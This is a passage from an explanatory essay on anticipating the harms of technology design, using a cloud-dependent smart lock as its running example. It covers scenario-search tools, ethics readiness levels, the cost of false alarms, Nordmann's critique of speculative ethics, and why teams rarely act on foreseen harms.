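A scenario workshop usually produces three to five stories, according to a review that Abdelwahed and colleagues cite. Often the group picks the two factors it considers most uncertain and combines them into four stories, which leaves out any future that depends on a third factor. Fifty one-line scenarios would leave fewer gaps, but a designer can't tell from "the server fails in winter" who is outside or what they are carrying.

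Polyscene searches for gaps systematically:

1. An analyst lists the actors, what they want, and the events that can happen, with the conditions and effects of each.
2. The analyst chooses the *drivers*, the uncertain facts that distinguish one future from another.
3. The analyst sets a limit on the number of events in a story.
4. The program searches every permitted sequence and produces one scenario for each combination of drivers that it can reach.

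Two stories that reach the same ending by different routes count as one, so the analyst doesn't have to read dozens of variations.

In one case study, the model described relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States on 1 January 2021. Its 15 drivers were whether each pair of countries was at war, which gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. The program could reach eight of these combinations with at most five events. Five pairs were at war in at least one scenario, and three of those pairs had fought by January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs had fought by then.

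This is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers built the model after the wars had happened. They offer the comparison as an illustration, not a separate test, and they count a two-day exchange of strikes as a war. In the scenario where only Iran and the United States fight, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States first bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran retaliated.

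A second case study, on shipping routes, had clearer gaps. The scenarios for the Suez Canal included ships taking a longer route, as they did from December 2023. They did not include the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo and others ran short of parts, because that chain had more events than the program allowed. Raising the limit could fill this gap but would take more computing time. Even with a higher limit, the scenarios could not have shown Maersk moving cargo across Panama by rail, because the model contained no railway. The program covers everything that can happen in the model, but it would miss an insurer who looks for signs of dementia in a lock's records unless somebody had added an insurer to the model.

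The lock's designers could get some of the benefit with pencil and paper. Suppose they choose three yes-or-no questions: whether the maker still runs the server, whether the network works, and whether the resident controls the account. The answers can combine in eight ways. In six of them, the server is off or unreachable, so a lock that depends on it won't open. In the other two, the lock works, and either the resident or the landlord decides who gets in. Three detailed stories therefore cover all eight combinations, though a fourth would be useful to separate a temporary network failure from a bankruptcy, which is usually permanent.

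### Discussing a design early or late

The control dilemma also applies to scenario discussions. By the time the designers know the details of the lock, they may have ordered fifty thousand metal casings without a keyhole.

De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, proposes asking different questions as a technology matures. *Outcomes-oriented* ethics assesses what a technology might do to people. *Meaning-oriented* ethics examines the promises and assumptions that people attach to it now, including who shapes these visions and who will have to live with the results. A technology's *ethics readiness* is how far it is ready for detailed ethical scrutiny. De Jong links this to technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that NASA developed to describe how close a technology is to use:

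| Readiness level | State of the technology | Suitable approach | A question about the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Idea or proof of concept | Mainly meaning-oriented | Why should opening a front door depend on a company? |
| 4–6 | Tested prototype | Both | What could a landlord learn from the log? |
| 7–9 | Demonstration, then sale | Mainly outcomes-oriented | How many tenants have asked for a metal key? |

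De Jong applies the scale to quantum technologies, which exploit the behaviour of matter at very small scales. Quantum computing and communication are at the lowest levels, while quantum sensors are close to use or already in use. Yet ethicists have discussed the possible effects of quantum computers and networks more than those of sensors. De Jong allows an exception for severe risks. A large quantum computer could break widely used encryption, so it may be reasonable to prepare for that now, if the expectation is realistic. It remains an open question when such exceptions are justified.

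The proposal gives a team something useful to discuss when it has only a sketch. But readiness levels measure whether a device works, not how much anyone knows about its effects. The lock combines a familiar motor, radio and phone app, so it would reach level nine long before anyone had rented for eight years from a landlord who reads its log. Designers can also know a good deal about the effects of a lock that exists only on paper, because owners of other locks have already seen their servers shut down.

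It may work better to schedule each discussion according to when the decision becomes expensive to change. The designers would discuss the keyhole before ordering the casings. They could wait until the first trial to decide how long to keep records, since an update can change that. Making the lock easier to revise postpones some of these dates, but de Jong points out that flexibility can't remove a danger like broken encryption.

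### More warnings and more false alarms

A team that wants to catch more harms has to take weaker warnings seriously, and more of those will be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lock's designers imagine 100 harms, of which 10 would occur if nobody did anything. A workshop flags 8 of these 10 and 27 of the others. It has caught most of the real harms, but the share of its warnings that are right is only:

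8 ÷ (8 + 27) ≈ 0.23, or 23 per cent

The workshop correctly dismissed 63 of the 90 harms that would never occur. Most of its warnings are still wrong because such harms outnumber the real ones nine to one, not because the participants were careless.

A manager who hears that 77 per cent of the warnings are false may want to ignore them all. Suppose, however, that a remedy costs 2 and always works. Acting on all 35 warnings costs 70 and prevents eight harms, so it is worthwhile if a harm costs more than 8.75 on average (70 ÷ 8). The table compares this with a stricter workshop, which flags 5 real harms and 5 others, and with acting on everything anyone imagined:

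| Policy | Remedies | Harms prevented | Warnings that are right | Net benefit if a harm costs 40 | Net benefit if a harm costs 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stricter workshop | 10 | 5 | 50% | 180 | 30 |
| Original workshop | 35 | 8 | 23% | 250 | 10 |
| Act on everything | 100 | 10 | 10% | 200 | −100 |

If a harm costs 40, the designers should act on all 35 warnings, even though most of them are wrong. If a harm costs 10, acting on all 35 is still better than doing nothing, but acting on only the stricter workshop's 10 warnings is better still, because the other 25 remedies would cost 50 and prevent only three more harms, worth 30 in total.

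The designers can often do better by checking a warning before paying for the remedy. Suppose that asking a tenants' group or an engineer about each of the 35 warnings costs 0.2, and that this keeps 7 of the 8 warnings about real harms and dismisses 20 of the 27 false alarms. The checks cost 7 and the 14 remaining remedies cost 28. If a harm costs 10, the net benefit is 35, more than for any policy in the table. If a harm costs 40, the net benefit is 245, slightly less than acting on all 35 warnings, because the checks wrongly dismissed one warning about a real harm.

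Real remedies can also create new problems, as the stored list of permitted phones does by helping thieves. They can also remove something people value. Without the log, for example, a parent can't see from the office that a child has got home. Teams may overlook such losses if they look only for trouble. Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich (2025), in *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction*, reviewed 40 methods for anticipating the effects of technology and found that 23 concentrate on problems, four of them on dystopias or catastrophes, while 17 consider both good and bad outcomes. A team that uses one of the 23 should ask separately what each remedy would take away from people who like the lock as it is.

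False alarms also make people less willing to listen. A manager who paid for 27 unnecessary remedies may refuse the next one. The designers should therefore say from the start that they expect most of their warnings to be wrong, and explain why they want to act anyway.

### Distant possibilities and present problems

An afternoon spent on the insurer of year nine is an afternoon not spent on the abusive partner who could misuse the lock in its first week. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a general argument of this kind about *nanotechnology*, which works with matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Ethicists were debating whether it would let people read minds or live for ever. The main argument of Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, runs roughly as follows:

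1. Ethical concern is scarce, so people who spend it on one question have less for others.
2. Debates about distant technologies begin with "if this becomes possible" and then treat the consequence as something that is coming.
3. The "if" often has little support.
4. Technologies that already exist, or soon will, raise questions that need attention now.
5. Ethicists who debate the distant technologies are therefore wasting a scarce resource.

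For the second premise, Nordmann uses research on ageing as an example. It is fair to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. But people can drop the "if" and claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

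Devices that let paralysed people spell out words through concentration illustrate the third premise. Users could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute in 2006. The draft minutes of one workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, the devices might match natural speech by 2020. But two measurements can't establish a rate of progress. Users would reach about 22 letters a minute in 2020 if the speed kept rising by the same amount each year, but about 180,000 if it kept multiplying by 20 every four years.

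In defense of speculation, the editors of a book on nanotechnology argued that even remote possibilities deserve consideration if they would be disruptive enough, because worrying needlessly does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, answer that this ignores what else ethicists could have done with the time. While ethicists debated machines that read thoughts, they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which helps patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter moods and even personalities. They also gave little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

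The first premise is partly wrong, since the supply of ethical concern can grow. In 2003, researchers complained of a shortage of serious work on the ethics of nanotechnology. By 2009, as Nordmann and Rip themselves report, the field had a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. Exciting visions may have attracted some of those authors and their funding. But a product team has a fixed number of hours before launch, so the premise is nearly true for the lock's designers.

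The third premise requires somebody to judge which futures are too remote, and people can get this wrong. One of Nordmann's examples of a speculative future was human-level artificial intelligence by 2050, which looks much less remote now than it did in 2007. Even a remote possibility can deserve attention if the harm would be large enough, as with broken encryption. Nordmann objects to a weaker inference, that a future deserves attention merely because nobody can prove it impossible.

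Other replies defend speculation because it helps people learn about the present. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that it can bring out values and raise questions that people would otherwise overlook, and suggest new ways to frame an issue. The philosopher Grunwald also accepts speculation if people make clear what knowledge it rests on, but would call it exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. Nordmann and Rip take a similar position, accepting that ethicists have to speculate to some extent and asking for "reality checks" on the promises behind a vision.

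Nordmann also argues that even if time weren't scarce, people who judge a distant future would have no good standard to judge it by. They can't assume that human nature is fixed or that today's values will still apply, and it would be paternalistic to decide for people who don't exist yet. Nordmann would rather ask why anyone should now accept a particular promise about the future. This is a good question to ask about the lock, but it doesn't make questions about the future meaningless, because tenants in 2038 will still need to get through the door even if their ideas about privacy are different.

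The lock's designers could handle the trade-off by asking whether a distant possibility affects a decision they have to make now. The insurer's interest in dementia does, because they are deciding how much the lock should record, and recording less would also protect people from an abusive partner today. They can spend ten minutes on it. Whether locks should one day recognise residents by their brain activity doesn't affect any current decision, so that question can wait.

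### Why discussion often fails to change a design

A team can handle all five trade-offs sensibly and still build the lock it had already planned. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap between opinion and practice in interviews with 20 computer science researchers at ten North American institutions. All 20 said it was important to consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had experienced some, but none looked for them proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time thinking about them, and four said they spent none.

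One reason was that they had no procedure. Concerns came up by chance in lab meetings, and nobody reported using existing tools such as the Envisioning Cards. Pang later helped develop Blip, which addresses the lack of a procedure but not the other obstacles.

Deadlines and rewards were another obstacle. Universities reward publications, and one researcher described the temptation to keep going and get results instead of stopping to think. Participants mostly considered consequences when a form required it, as in a grant application or a paper's ethics statement. Researchers usually write that statement after finishing the work, and one participant said reviewers hardly consider it when deciding whether to accept a paper.

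Many participants also thought someone else was responsible for the problem. Some relied on their university's review board, although US rules require these boards to protect the people in a study and don't allow the boards to consider effects on society. Others believed that good intentions made harm unlikely, or that nobody would use a prototype. One team released a demonstration expecting few visitors, but it received more than a million inputs designed to expose its faults.

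Whether foreseeing harm helps prevent it depends heavily on who has authority over the work. A doctoral student's supervisor stopped an idea because people might misuse it. Another participant had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and remarked that "that is kind of why they were funding us". More foresight would have made little difference to that project, because the funder wanted the outcome.

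Do and colleagues studied only a small sample of university researchers, and suspect that companies have more reason to look for harm because they have more users and face public anger more directly. But company designers face some of the same obstacles. For *Values by Design Imaginaries*, Wong (2020) interviewed user-experience professionals (who study users and design interfaces) at large technology companies and observed meetups in the San Francisco Bay Area. These professionals were also trying to change their own organisations, for instance by persuading colleagues to take a more human-centred view of values. They often relied on what Wong calls "soft resistance", quietly pushing for more attention to values while appearing to carry on business as usual.

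People with enough authority to change a product wouldn't need to work so indirectly. Wong chose participants who already saw values as part of their job, so the study can't show how common such efforts are. Other employees probably do less, as the Farsight interviews at Google suggest.

Wong also found that people sometimes did not recognise speculative designs as criticism, and warns that companies could adopt such designs for the purposes they were meant to question. For example, managers shown the fictional price list that charges former partners €9 a month for the log may treat it as a product proposal and ask how many people would subscribe.

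Suppose a designer at the lock's maker presents the midnight bankruptcy scenario in January, two months before the trade fair. Everyone agrees it is worrying. But the product manager's bonus depends on launching in March. The head of engineering, who controls the casing, isn't at the meeting, and the people who would be locked out in year six aren't customers yet. The team writes "consider keyhole" in the minutes and launches on time without one.

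The team could have prepared better by listing the decisions that were still open, who could change each one, and how long a delay the company would accept. It would then have invited the head of engineering or held the meeting earlier. It could also have chosen a less demanding method. According to the ratings in Diefenbach and colleagues' list, 17 of the 40 methods need a lot of time, money or expertise, while 11, including the futures wheel, need little.

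The company could also require the person who decides on each proposed change to accept or reject it in writing, with a reason. This stops a warning from being recorded in the minutes and then forgotten, but it doesn't give a manager a reason to accept a change that would cost the company money. Customers and governments can provide that reason. If a housing association refuses to buy locks without a keyhole, the product manager can no longer meet the sales target by leaving the keyhole out.
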